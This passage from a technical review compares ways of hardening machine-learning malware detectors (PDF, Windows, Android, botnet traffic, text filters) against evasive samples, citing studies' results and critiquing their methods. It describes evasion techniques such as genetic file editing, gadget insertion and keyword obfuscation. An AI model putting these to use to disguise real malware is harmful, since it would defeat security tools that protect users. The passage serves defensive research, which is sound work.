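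This makes the detection figures hard to interpret. Lowering the original MalConv's threshold would also have caught more malware and flagged more benign files, without any new samples. Rullo doesn't compare the detectors at the same false positive rate, so some or even most of the improvement could have come from MalConv flagging more files overall. Montaruli and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the false positive rate at 1%, and their gains on real malware were much smaller.

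Phantomware's robustness result has the same problem. The fine-tuned detectors caught 1,886 of 1,961 evasive samples (96%), but the attacks had optimised those samples against the original MalConv. An attacker who ran a new search against a fine-tuned detector might evade detection considerably more often.

New campaigns can also change in ways that no file-editing search would produce. Rullo gives the example of a ransomware family that stops encrypting files directly and instead injects code into another process, which encrypts them. The attacks used here preserve the original program's behaviour, so they can produce many disguised copies of the old version but not the new behaviour.

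## How it compares with gradient-based and feature-space hardening

Making an evasive sample by editing a real Windows program takes thousands of times as long as using a gradient to change the program's features. If gradient-based samples hardened a detector as well as edited programs do, developers would need to edit real files only to test the hardened detector.

The fast methods are feature-space hardening, in which the developer alters the feature vector instead of a real object, and gradient-based hardening, in which the developer uses a gradient instead of trial and error to choose the changes. A method can be one without being the other. Tong and colleagues, for example, tested feature-space hardening on PDF detectors without using gradients.

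### Four PDF detectors

Two of the four detectors, SL2013 and its successor Hidost, use a file's structure. Each feature records whether a particular path through the PDF's tree of objects exists. The path /OpenAction/JS, for instance, shows that the document runs a script when someone opens it. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which uses content and metadata, such as the file's size and how often certain keywords appear. PDFRate-R keeps these features as numbers, while PDFRate-B records only whether each one is zero. All four use a support vector machine with a curved boundary.

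Tong and colleagues hardened the detectors in two ways. In the realistic version, they ran the genetic search EvadeML on 40 malicious training files and retrained the detector on the results, for up to ten rounds. In the feature-space version, they looked for the vector x that minimises

Q(x) = f(x) + λ · ‖x − x_M‖²,

where x_M is the original malicious file's vector and f is the detector's score. With yes-or-no features, the squared distance is just the number of features changed, so at λ = 0.005 a change is worthwhile if it lowers the score by more than 0.005. The search tries one randomly chosen feature at a time and restarts from several random points.

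They then ran EvadeML from scratch against every detector, using 100 files held back from training. The table shows the share of those files that EvadeML could not get past the detector.

| Detector | No hardening | Retrained on EvadeML's files | Retrained on altered features | Altered features, some held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (structure) | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost (structure) | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
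| PDFRate-R (content, numbers) | 2% | 96% | 100% | Not tested |
| PDFRate-B (content, yes or no) | 100% | Not needed | 100% | 100% |

(An earlier version of EvadeML had evaded SL2013 every time, but Tong and colleagues found that a bug had made it evaluate the wrong feature vectors.)

Feature-space retraining left the two structure-based detectors with 30 to 38 evasions per 100 files, compared with two to four after retraining on real files. It worked fully on PDFRate-R, but it noticeably lowered the detection rate on unaltered files at false positive rates below 1.5%, the range in which most operators would run a detector. Retraining on EvadeML's files caused no such loss.

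PDFRate-B resisted EvadeML without retraining. It uses the same 135 features as PDFRate-R, but reduces them to yes-or-no values. This probably explains the difference, because EvadeML can keep raising a count by inserting more objects but can change a yes-or-no feature only once. A developer might therefore gain more from simplifying the features than from hardening the model.

### Holding conserved features fixed

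The last column of the table shows the results when Tong and colleagues stopped the feature-space attack from altering *conserved features*, which an attacker can't change individually without breaking the malware.

In the four-rule firewall, an attack that could alter any feature would switch off rules 1, 2 and 3 and produce a request that triggers no rules. Many harmless requests also trigger none, so the training data would contain identical vectors with opposite labels. The firewall could catch the attack only by flagging those harmless requests too. But the available manipulations can't switch off rule 3. If the feature-space attack must leave that rule on, its worst vector triggers rule 3 alone and scores 2. Raising the rule's weight from 2 to 4 catches that vector and also the real evasive request, which triggers rules 3 and 4.

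To find the conserved features of a malicious PDF, Tong and colleagues deleted each object in turn and ran the remaining file in a sandbox. If deleting an object stopped the malicious behaviour, they tried replacing that object with one from a benign file and ran the sandbox again. The object's path counted as conserved only if the replacement also stopped the malicious behaviour.

Malicious files differ, so the researchers then merged the lists. They dropped a path if at least three times as many files could do without it as needed it. This left eight conserved features for SL2013, seven for Hidost and four for PDFRate-B. Most of these features concern scripts, but they also include /Pages, which ordinary PDFs contain too.

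Ordinary feature selection doesn't find the conserved features. When Tong and colleagues trained a linear model to keep only its eight most useful features for SL2013, just three were conserved. The model had to keep 510 features to include all eight conserved ones. Feature selection picks features that help predict malware, even if attackers can easily change them. A missing author name, for example, may be a good sign of malware simply because attackers don't bother to add one.

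An expert's guess about which features to hold fixed isn't reliable either. Fixing only the script-related features made SL2013 resist all 100 attacks, but Hidost resisted only 53%, fewer than the 70% it resisted with nothing fixed. Fixing the full list also restored much of the clean performance that unrestricted feature-space retraining had lost. The method still requires editing real files and running them, but the developer can do this once, before training, instead of during every search.

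### Hardening against one real attack

When Tong and colleagues tried five other attacks, retraining on EvadeML's files mostly did worse than the alternative, though it had looked like the better choice for structure-based detectors until then.

MalGAN, which trains a neural network to add benign-looking features to malware, evaded most of the EvadeML-hardened detectors every time but never evaded those trained with conserved features held fixed. The Mimicry+ attack, which makes a malicious file resemble the benign files with the lowest scores, also evaded the EvadeML-hardened PDFRate-R in most cases, while feature-space retraining remained robust. Another attack rewrote keywords as character codes, turning /JS into /#4a#53, so that PDFRate's feature extractor no longer recognised them. The EvadeML-hardened PDFRate-R detected 30% of those files, while the version retrained on altered features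 detected all of them.

Reverse Mimicry was harder for every method to defend against. It inserts a malicious script into a benign PDF, often at a path that SL2013 and Hidost don't record. Retraining can't fully make up for a feature the detector lacks. Holding conserved features fixed still gave better results than classifying files by those features alone.

The comparison makes realistic hardening look somewhat weaker than it is. EvadeML attacked only 40 training files, whereas the standard retraining procedure attacks all the malicious training files, of which there were 5,586 here. The feature-space detectors may therefore have been trained on far more evasive samples. MalGAN also changes feature vectors and produces no PDF files, so it is more like the attack used in feature-space hardening. The comparison also counts PDFRate-B as EvadeML-hardened although it wasn't retrained, so its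 failures aren't evidence about retraining. But EvadeML-hardened versions of SL2013, Hidost and PDFRate-R also failed, so a developer shouldn't rely on samples from one search.

### Text, botnets and Windows programs

Dyrmishi and colleagues compared realistic and unrealistic samples in three fields and measured how long each attack takes. The last column shows their times scaled up to 10,000 samples.

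| Field | Attack | Realistic? | Seconds per sample | 10,000 samples, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | DeepWordBug | No | 0.15 | 25 minutes |
| Text | PWWS | Yes | 0.57 | 1.6 hours |
| Text | TextFooler | Yes | 0.70 | 1.9 hours |
| Botnet traffic | PGD | No | 0.12 | 20 minutes |
| Botnet traffic | FENCE | Yes | 0.95 | 2.6 hours |
| Windows malware | PGD | No | 0.002 | 20 seconds |
| Windows malware | MoEvA2 | No | 36 | 100 hours |
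| Windows malware | AIMED | Yes | 45.3 | 126 hours |

#### Text filters

DeepWordBug, TextFooler and PWWS all search for edits to real sentences, so this comparison is about realism, not gradients. DeepWordBug misspells influential words, turning "poorly" into "pKorly", while the other two replace words with synonyms. A proofreading program filtered out 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful samples but only 7.31% of TextFooler's.

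The researchers trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on film reviews, offensive tweets and news topics. They trained each hardened model for one pass through ordinary text and four through altered text. The table shows the share of attacked texts that the models classified correctly.

| Texts | Attack in the test | Ordinary training | Trained on misspellings | Trained on TextFooler's synonyms |
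|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Film reviews | PWWS | 12.22% | 19.57% | 27.51% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% |
| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.45% | 28.01% | 44.95% |
| News topics | TextFooler | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |
| News topics | PWWS | 32.37% | 39.87% | 45.72% |

Training on misspellings gave between 12% and 56% of the improvement that training on synonyms did. Using 20 passes over the misspellings instead of five didn't close the gap. Training on synonyms from TextFooler also protected against PWWS, but both attacks replace words with synonyms, so this isn't a strong test of whether the protection carries over to other attacks.

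Training the tweet filter on misspellings also lowered its accuracy on unaltered tweets from 81.04% to 77.11%, while training on synonyms lowered it to 78.47%. Using misspellings would save a developer about an hour and a half per 10,000 samples, which hardly seems worth it. But even the filter trained on synonyms misclassified more than half of the attacked tweets.

#### Botnet traffic

The detectors were neural networks that look for traffic from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Before hardening, the detectors correctly labelled none of FENCE's altered samples for the Neris botnet, 84.85% for Rbot and 70.84% for Virut. Training on either PGD samples or FENCE's own samples raised all three figures to 100%.

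PGD also did less harm to ordinary detection. For Virut, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.800 to 0.788 with PGD and to 0.719 with FENCE.

None of PGD's samples satisfied the known rules of network traffic, but this result is weaker support for training on unrealistic samples than it looks. FENCE is also a gradient attack. It changes the feature with the steepest gradient, then adjusts related features to keep the totals consistent. PGD follows the same network's gradient without those adjustments, so the experiment compares two gradient attacks, neither of which edits recorded traffic. The Rbot detector was also poor to begin with. Its area under the ROC curve was only 0.635, where guessing gives 0.5.

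#### Windows malware

The Windows detector was a random forest of 100 trees with 24,222 features. Dyrmishi and colleagues attacked 1,500 malicious training files with each method and retrained the forest on the results. AIMED, the realistic attack, edits programs with a genetic algorithm and checks in a sandbox that they still work. MoEvA2 also uses a genetic algorithm but alters only the features, under rules such as keeping the number of imported functions consistent with the recorded total.

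| Samples added | Accuracy on unaltered files | AIMED's files caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.60% | 76.25% |
| PGD | 90.60% | 76.83% |
| MoEvA2 without its rules | 90.71% | 75.35% |
| MoEvA2 | 90.60% | 75.75% |
| AIMED | 91.20% | 95.24% |

Only AIMED's samples helped. Increasing the number of unrealistic samples to 6,000 made no difference. AIMED takes 45.3 seconds per sample, so making 1,500 one at a time takes about 19 hours, compared with three seconds for PGD.

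Hardening with MoEvA2 didn't help, even though it takes almost as long as AIMED, uses the same kind of search, and followed all the researchers' written rules. Its samples changed mainly byte-frequency features, because those were the easiest to alter within the rules, while AIMED also changed many features that record imported functions. A search can therefore follow rules that exclude impossible samples and still miss the changes that real edits make.

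### Do direction and size explain the difference?

Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that unrealistic samples help when they move in nearly the same direction as realistic ones and go about as far. They measured direction with cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for changes at right angles. They measured size, which they call aggressiveness, as

distance from the original to the altered sample / distance from the original to the nearest correctly classified example of the target class.

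A malicious file that moves 2 units, when the nearest correctly classified benign file is 4 units away, has a value of 0.5. The averages were:

| Case | Similarity of direction | Size, unrealistic | Size, realistic | Did unrealistic samples help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | Partly |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | Partly |
| Neris botnet | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | Fully |
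| Rbot botnet | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | Fully |
| Virut botnet | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | Fully |
| Windows malware (PGD) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | No |

The explanation separates Windows malware from the other cases but doesn't account for the rest of the table. The two text attacks make changes of almost the same size, yet misspellings gave only partial protection. For Neris and Virut, protection was complete even though the realistic changes were about four times as large as the unrealistic ones. The researchers describe the two as similar.

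The Windows figures are also doubtful. The paper reports a standard deviation of 629.34 for MoEvA2, whose mean is 0.02, and zero for AIMED, whose mean is 42.26. The two deviations were probably swapped. If so, a few very large values dominate AIMED's average, and a typical AIMED sample may have moved much less than 42 times the distance to the nearest benign file.

The similarity figure is strange too. PGD changed almost every feature and MoEvA2 only a small group, but both have an average similarity to AIMED of 0.39, with the same standard deviation of 0.17. This could happen if the calculation compared the altered files instead of the changes made to them. PGD and MoEvA2 both moved files so little that their altered files would be almost identical to the originals, and so to each other.

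For text, the researchers also report that TextFooler's samples are more varied than DeepWordBug's. But their measure sums the samples' distances from the centre instead of averaging them, so an attack with more successful samples can score higher without being more varied.

They also offer a simpler explanation, that the attacks on botnet detectors exploit the same feature. Both PGD and FENCE made their largest changes to the number of bytes sent from port 443, which carries encrypted web traffic, so a detector that learns not to rely on that number is protected from both. A developer could check for this overlap by listing the features that each attack changes most, but three fields are too few to show how well it predicts success.

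### Gradients from a substitute model

Dyrmishi and colleagues couldn't run PGD directly on their Windows detector because it was a forest, which has no gradient. They trained a neural network on the same data, ran PGD against it, and added the resulting samples to the forest's training data, an approach that works only if the two models share weaknesses.

PGD's small changes are also poorly suited to trees, because many may cross none of the forest's thresholds. Adding a file with only such changes to the training data is much like counting the original twice. This may be true of many of the PGD samples, which would explain why even 6,000 of them had no effect.

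Maiorca, Biggio and colleagues had already reported a similar failure in *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* (2017). Their detector looked for malicious files in Flash, a format once common for web animations and games. It used the 50 most useful of several thousand features, which counted things such as images, scripts and calls to system functions. They attacked a support vector machine by following its gradient, and used the same samples against a random forest.

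With 100 changes per file, the attack evaded the support vector machines completely, while the forest still caught 40% of the samples at a 5% false positive rate. The researchers warn that this doesn't prove the forest is more secure, since an attack designed for trees might do better. They then took 1,000 malicious training files and made versions of each with 50, 100 and 150 changes. Retraining both kinds of model on these 3,000 samples barely improved robustness.

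They blame the features. Suppose a detector has a 2% error rate, which rises to 40% under attack, and the best possible model for the attacked data would have an error rate of 10%. Retraining could then recover at most 30 of the 38 points lost. The other eight come from malware that now has the same features as benign files, and no model can separate identical vectors. In the paper's notation,

E_a(f\*) − E(f\*) = [E_a(f′) − E(f\*)] + [E_a(f\*) − E_a(f′)],

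where E is the error before the attack, E_a is the error after it, f\* is the best model for the original data and f′ is the best model for the attacked data. The first bracket is the loss due to the features, and the second is the loss that retraining can recover.

To estimate the first bracket, Maiorca and colleagues measured how much the malicious and benign distributions overlap. An attack with 100 changes raised their upper limit on the unavoidable error by 0.076 against the original model and by 0.131 against the retrained one. The rise would be 0.5 if an attack made two separate classes identical, so unless the classes already overlapped heavily, these figures suggest that the features caused only part of the failure. The calculation also assumes that both classes have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread. Because it uses attacks on the support vector machine, it doesn't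 show whether the forest failed because of its features or because the samples targeted another model.

The gradient samples did help with later malware. When the researchers trained new models on files from before 2016, adding altered samples raised the forest's detection rate on 2016 files from 65.7% to 75%. But they didn't hold the false positive rate fixed in that test, so the retrained forest may simply have flagged more files.

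### When the detector is a neural network

The clearest evidence that a gradient isn't enough comes from a commercial antivirus model. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues compared gradient-based hardening with AutoRobust, their reinforcement-learning method for editing reports of what a program did when it ran. At each step, AutoRobust chooses what kind of edit to make, which of 13 sections to edit, and where the new text comes from. It can also use a tool that identifies the entries that most influence the model's decision.

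The edits have to be consistent. If AutoRobust renames malicious.exe to hello.exe in the list of files, it makes the same change in the commands that run the program. It also never removes an entry, so an attacker could in principle produce every altered report by changing the program.

An average report has about 1,000 entries, and the researchers allowed up to 1,000 or 2,000 edits. The table shows how often a newly trained attacker succeeded against each model.

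| Task | Hardening | Up to 1,000 edits | Up to 2,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware or benign | None | 73.8% | 80.2% |
| Malware or benign | Gradient-based | 72.2% | 71.8% |
| Malware or benign | AutoRobust | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| Which malware family | None | 100% | 99.8% |
| Which malware family | Gradient-based | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Which malware family | AutoRobust | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Accuracy on unaltered reports was about 99% for all the models, so gradient-based hardening did almost no harm, but it also gave almost no protection. The malware came from only three families, and the new attacker could make only the kinds of edit that AutoRobust had used in training, so the near-zero success rates may not hold for other malware or other edits. These limits don't weaken the finding that gradient-based hardening failed, because even this restricted attacker beat it easily.

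AutoRobust is a compromise between the two approaches. It is a feature-space method because it edits the detector's input rather than the program, but it allows only edits that correspond to something a program could do. The defender doesn't have to rerun the program after each edit, but an attacker would still have to build a working program to use the result.

#### Raw bytes

Gradients have been more useful for detectors that read a program's raw bytes. Attackers can add bytes that the program doesn't execute, swap instructions for equivalent ones, or move blocks of code elsewhere and link them with jumps. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) tested how well training protects against such attacks. According to CPS-VO's progress report on that research, *Securing Safety-Critical Machine Learning Algorithms* (2023), plain data augmentation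 didn't stop the best attacks, but training on samples from a general gradient-guided method, borrowed from other fields with discrete inputs, improved robustness.

In most cases, training a detector on a weaker, faster version of an attack also hardened it against the full attack. In the best case, this cut one attack's success rate from 90% to 5%. A developer may therefore be able to save time by spending less effort on each realistic sample instead of switching to unrealistic ones. Training on some attacks also helped against others, whereas training PDF detectors with EvadeML did not.

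Speed remains a problem. In *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, Lucas, Lin and colleagues (2024) note that developers need adversarial samples for testing as well as training. They found substitute measures that took about 20% to 50% of the usual computation and could pick the most robust detector from a group.

#### A detector that adapts each month

Li and colleagues compared PGD with MalGuise, the tree search that patches function calls in real Windows programs. Their detector turns each program into an image and classifies it with a neural network first trained on photographs. It adapts to new malware every month using older labelled files and 500 recent ones. PGD slightly changes every pixel of the image, which generally wouldn't produce a working program.

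The researchers hardened the detector with each method and attacked every version with both methods. The table averages the results over five monthly updates and three false positive rates, from 0.5% to 2%. For PGD training, it shows the version that used attacks on both older and recent files. "Small" and "large" refer to limits of 2 and 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The PGD attack in the test used the large limit.

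| Hardening | PGD success | MalGuise success | Unaltered malware caught | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| PGD, small changes | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| PGD, large changes | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| MalGuise, recent files only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise, recent and older files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Neither method protected reliably against the other attack. Training with large PGD changes seems to lower MalGuise's success slightly, but the difference is much smaller than the variation between months, and the detector caught much less of the ordinary malware. Even against PGD, training with small changes worked only if the attacker also made small changes. The attack succeeded 3.2% of the time with small changes and 75.9% with large ones.

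The MalGuise results matter more for a detector that receives real files. They also show that realistic hardening need not be slow. Attacking only the recent files took about half an hour with 30 parallel workers, so the whole update was slightly quicker than the PGD versions in the table. Attacking the older files as well added nearly 18 hours and cut ordinary detection by more than half.

Li and colleagues attribute that fall in detection to MalGuise's changes being specific to each program, so that training on them helps the detector little with others. But the altered files also replaced the older malware in the training data instead of being added to it, and the resulting loss of many unaltered examples may be a simpler explanation. Keeping the originals, as most retraining methods do, might have prevented much of the fall.

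The benefit of hardening was also small in absolute terms, because MalGuise seldom evaded this detector even without hardening, whereas it evaded MalConv more than 90% of the time. The researchers suggest that the image network ignores small local changes. The detector missed about 30% of unaltered malware with or without hardening on recent files, which is a larger problem than the 13% of detected files that MalGuise could disguise.

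### When each method is worth using

Realistic search is the safest choice for a tree ensemble with many linked features. Neither PGD samples from a substitute network nor MoEvA2's feature changes helped the Windows forest, and adding more of them didn't help because they were the wrong kind of change. The main danger is relying on a single search, as EvadeML's results show. If the search is too slow, a developer can attack only recent files or use a weaker version of the search before giving up on realism.

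Feature-space search makes sense when the developer knows which features an attacker can't change. It best suits binary features, because Tong and colleagues defined these "conserved" features only for binary data. It may also protect against a wider range of attacks than training on one realistic search. If the detector's input is close to a plain record of behaviour, as the antivirus model's is, consistent edits to that record can give nearly the same benefit as edits to real programs.

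Gradient-based hardening needs a differentiable model and an attacker who exploits the same features that the gradient identifies. The botnet detectors met both conditions, and some raw-byte detectors also benefited. SecSVM, for linear models, and the robust tree learners don't need evasive samples if the developer can describe the attacker's options as changes to features.

A small trial can settle which method to use for a particular detector. The developer makes a few hundred samples with each method and retrains one copy of the detector on each set. The developer then sets both copies to the same false positive rate and runs new attacks on them using real edits. With AIMED, making 300 training samples would take just under four hours. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that unrealistic samples that don't help in small numbers don't help in large numbers either, so their failure in the trial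 is a good reason to stop using them.

The trial requires a realistic attack, even if the developer ends up training on samples that are easier to generate. Dyrmishi and colleagues designed their study for defenders who don't have such an attack or can't run it often enough for training. These defenders can still use PGD or a feature-space search, but they can't tell whether their detector will become fully robust, as the botnet detectors did, or gain nothing, as the Windows forest did.

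## Whether robustness survives other attackers, new manipulations and time

A developer can test a hardened detector only against attacks that exist today. Once the detector is in use, attackers may search differently, use manipulations the developer never considered, or write malware unlike anything in the training data. PDF detectors hardened with EvadeML's samples have already proved fragile against other attacks. Rullo criticises earlier evaluations of hardened malware detectors for using the same attack to make both the training and test samples.

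McFadden and colleagues tested robustness to other attackers, new manipulations and time on seven Android malware detectors: a random forest, two linear models and four neural networks. Their data contains 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024, about a tenth of them malicious. They trained each detector on apps from either 2021 or 2022, tested it on later ones, and repeated every experiment with ten random seeds.

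### An attack that learns a policy

The REPLICANT attack disguises malware by adding gadgets, self-contained pieces of code copied from benign apps. In the hardening experiments, the detectors use 10,000 of Drebin's yes-or-no features, and the attacker has 3,143 gadgets that each change at least one of them.

Most of the earlier searches start from scratch on each file. REPLICANT uses reinforcement learning to train a policy, a neural network that takes an app's current features and outputs a probability for each possible next step. The attacker can reuse this policy on apps that were not used in training.

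At each step, the policy first chooses whether to query the detector or modify the app. If it modifies the app, it picks a gadget, excluding any that would add nothing new or conflict with code already added. A successful evasion earns 100 points, and each gadget or failed query subtracts one. An attack that adds three gadgets, fails a query, adds one more gadget and then evades the detector earns 100 − 4 − 1 = 95 points. The policy therefore learns to evade with few changes and few queries. Unlike MAB-Malware's bandit, which scores each edit separately, it can also learn that a gadget works well only in apps with certain features.

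McFadden and colleagues first tested REPLICANT as an outside attacker with access only to labels. They trained the policy against a substitute detector, then allowed it up to 20 queries per app against another detector. Over 1,764 combinations of substitute and target, it evaded detection for 78.8% of the malware. MAB-Malware's method, adapted to the same gadgets, evaded it for 71.2%, and random choices did so for 59.4%, so the gadgets account for much of the success.

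The researchers also tried using only the substitute to craft each evasive app, then sending the app to the target unchanged. This worked only 43.3% of the time, so a developer who tests a detector by replaying samples made for another model can badly underestimate the risk.

Hardening used a white-box version of the policy, which receives the detector's score after every gadget and a reward of five times the drop in that score. If a gadget lowers the score from 0.93 to 0.73, the reward is one point. This version no longer has to decide when to query the detector.

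Both versions work on feature vectors, using a record of which features each gadget adds, so the researchers didn't have to build every altered app. That saves time, but some of the evasive samples may not correspond to working malware, since Scano and colleagues found that attacks that copy code this way sometimes broke the apps.

### Why the samples are more varied

McFadden and colleagues compared REPLICANT with APG, a greedy attack that ranks gadgets by how much they contribute to the detector's decision and adds the highest-ranked ones first. APG always produces the same result for the same app and detector.

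Suppose an attacker has to lower an app's score by at least 4, and five gadgets lower it by 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1. APG adds the first two and stops. If the developer retrains on the resulting sample, the detector may learn to ignore those two gadgets, but the other three together still lower the score by 4.5. The next round of APG would find them, but each round finds only one combination, so with thousands of gadgets, 15 rounds may leave most combinations untried.

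A policy in training would find many more. Any of six pairs of these gadgets evades the detector, as do many larger combinations. The policy first chooses gadgets almost at random, then gradually shifts towards those that work. Even late in training it samples each gadget according to its probabilities, so it sometimes tries the second-best or tenth-best. McFadden and colleagues keep every distinct evasive sample from training, including the clumsy early ones. A finished policy that always took its most probable action would produce far less variety.

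They retrain the detector on the samples, train a new policy from scratch against the retrained detector, and repeat this for 15 rounds. In one test, with the search budget doubling every five rounds, the loop produced about 52,000 distinct evasive samples.

The idea that wider exploration improves robustness already appeared in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018), which proposed measuring exploration by dividing the number of distinct evasive versions seen during training by the number of original malicious files. Of the networks it hardened with different attacks, each resisted the attack used in its own training, but all except one did poorly against at least one other attack.

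REPLICANT's samples may work better because of their number as well as their variety. Thousands of training attempts can produce far more samples than one greedy pass over each file, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. Retraining on equal numbers of samples from each attack would be a fairer test.

### Attack success after hardening

After 15 rounds, McFadden and colleagues attacked every hardened detector with the white-box version of REPLICANT and with APG. The table shows the attack success rate on malware from the two years after the training period.

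| Detector | Hardened with REPLICANT, attacked by REPLICANT | Hardened with REPLICANT, attacked by APG | Hardened with APG, attacked by REPLICANT | Hardened with APG, attacked by APG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 9.8% | 10.1% | 99.9% | 100% |
| SecSVM | 8.9% | 9.3% | 48.4% | 49.3% |
| Random forest | 1.9% | 3.7% | 77.4% | 7.8% |
| DeepDrebin (neural) | 7.2% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 13.6% |
| RAMDA (neural) | 16.0% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 19.6% |
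| HCC (neural) | 18.2% | 51.2% | 25.7% | 46.6% |
| DRMD (neural) | 7.6% | 8.8% | 86.4% | 12.2% |
| Average | 9.9% | 16.3% | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Testing a retrained detector only with the attack used to retrain it can overstate its robustness. After retraining on APG's samples, the random forest let through only 7.8% of APG's attacks but 77.4% of REPLICANT's, which used the same gadgets. After retraining on REPLICANT's samples, the forest resisted both attacks better than any other detector in the study.

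APG's samples gave the linear SVM no protection, even against APG. The SVM can learn to resist gadgets, because training on REPLICANT's samples cut APG's success against it to 10.1%. It seems more likely that APG kept finding new gadgets that the SVM treated as signs of a benign app, and that 15 rounds weren't enough to use them up.

The advantage of REPLICANT's samples doesn't hold for every detector. APG still evaded HCC in 51.2% of cases after HCC was trained on REPLICANT's samples, slightly more than after training on APG's own. Both kinds of hardening worked fairly well for DeepDrebin. A developer can't assume that a varied training attack will protect a particular model just because it does so on average.

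APG is also only partly a new attacker, since it chooses from the gadgets that REPLICANT used in training. The results show protection against another way of choosing manipulations, but this protection may not extend to other kinds of manipulation. On the Windows detector of Li and colleagues, neither PGD training nor MalGuise training reliably protected against the other attack.

Li and colleagues suggest running two detectors, each hardened against one kind of attack, and flagging a file if either does, but they haven't tested this. An attacker would then have to evade both detectors with the same file. But the detectors could raise different false alarms. If each flagged 1% of benign files, the pair could flag up to 2%, so the operator would need stricter thresholds to get back to 1% and would lose some detections.

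### What hardening costs on unaltered apps

Hardening with REPLICANT lowered the average F1 score in the first month of testing from 80.4 to 74.8 out of 100, while hardening with APG lowered it only to 77.3. The drop varied widely between detectors. The random forest's score fell from 83.3 to 81.8, while SecSVM's fell from 78.7 to 60.8.

The forest's small loss is surprising given how many evasive samples the method produces. Each detector trained on half of one year's apps, of which about a tenth were malicious, so the evasive samples probably outnumbered the real malware many times over. On PyPI, by contrast, adding an evasive version of every malicious package greatly reduced ordinary detection. The Android features may suit this kind of training better, because a gadget leaves all the malware's original features in place, while the Python search could hide them.

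McFadden and colleagues don't report detection at a fixed false positive rate, so it is hard to tell whether the lower F1 comes from missed malware or extra false alarms. The false positive rate also matters for the attack results, because a detector that flags more apps of every kind is harder to evade.

To attack every detector with the same files, the researchers used only malware that all the detectors caught before any alteration. The attack success rates therefore leave out malware that the detectors miss anyway, so a rate of 9.9% doesn't mean that the detector catches 90.1% of all malware.

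### Manipulations withheld from training

To test manipulations that the developer didn't anticipate, McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors using half of the gadgets and withheld the rest. They first attacked with only the gadgets used in training, then added the withheld ones in five steps, each a tenth of the full set.

REPLICANT evaded the detectors hardened on its samples 8.7% of the time when it used only the training gadgets, and 91.3% of the time when it used the full set. Against detectors hardened with APG, its success rate rose from 49.5% to 96.1%. The advantage of training on REPLICANT's more varied samples shrank from about 41 percentage points to 5.

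Like the gadgets used in training, the withheld ones were pieces of benign apps that add features to malware. The hardened detectors had apparently learned to discount particular pieces of benign code, but not added benign code in general. A real attacker could get new gadgets from other benign apps, and could also hide existing features with manipulations like those of Scano and colleagues.

The same failure is easy to reproduce in the retrained four-rule firewall, whose weights are 3, 2, 2 and 3 and whose threshold is still 4. As before, A switches off rule 1, and B switches off rule 2 but triggers rule 4. Now suppose an attacker discovers a new manipulation, C, which switches off rule 3. (This is a different C from the one that inserted a comment in the greedy-search example.)

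| Manipulations applied | Rules that fire | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3, 4 | 5 | Flagged |
| C | 1, 2 | 5 | Flagged |
| B and C | 1, 4 | 6 | Flagged |
| A and C | 2 | 2 | Evades |
| A, B and C | 4 | 3 | Evades |

The firewall's protection came from the new weight on rule 4, but an attacker who uses A and C never triggers that rule. Raising rule 3's weight to 4 instead also fails, because that fix relied on rule 3 staying on, and rule 3 was a conserved feature only as long as the attacker didn't have C.

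The developer could add both evasive requests to the training data and retrain again. Rules 2 and 4 would then each need a weight of at least 4, because one request now triggers only rule 2 and the other only rule 4. With those weights, the firewall would also flag every harmless request that triggers either rule. As the manipulation set grows, disguised attacks can look more like ordinary traffic, and the developer eventually needs better features rather than more samples.

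Tsingenopoulos and colleagues recommend training against all the manipulations an attacker could realistically make, and only those. They warn that training on the wrong ones can weaken a detector against other attacks. The advice is practical for their antivirus network, where few edits are permitted, but much harder to follow when any benign app can supply new manipulations.

McFadden and colleagues conclude that developers have to update the manipulation set as attackers change. They didn't test how quickly a detector recovers after retraining on newly discovered gadgets. The speed of recovery matters because attackers can use a new manipulation until the developer notices it, adds it to the search and retrains.

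### Robustness as malware changes

Detectors also lose accuracy without a deliberate attack. *DRMD* (2025), the study behind one of the seven detectors, describes how developers add features to benign apps while malware authors make theirs look more ordinary. The apps a detector receives therefore gradually become less like the ones it was trained on, which is called concept drift.

In McFadden and colleagues' data, unhardened detectors trained on 2021 apps missed 63.8% of malware from 2022, 86.6% from 2023 and 95.0% from 2024, averaged over all seven detectors and three sets of features. The malware they still caught also became easier to disguise. Using labels alone, REPLICANT got 70.0% of malware from the training year past the detectors, and 95.4% of malware from three years later.

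The usual remedy is active learning, in which the developer regularly chooses a few new apps for analysts to label and adds them to the training data. McFadden and colleagues chose the 400 apps a month, or about 13 a day, that the detector was least certain about. According to estimates cited in *DRMD*, an average company can review about 80 samples a day by hand, while up to 10,000 apps a day reach Google's app store. A company could therefore label the 400, but nowhere near all the new apps.

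The researchers compared five ways of maintaining the detectors over three years. F1 over time summarises the monthly scores, again out of 100. The last two columns give the success rates over time of REPLICANT's white-box and label-only versions.

| Maintenance | F1 over time | White-box success | Label-only success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Monthly updates | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
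| Hardening at the start | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
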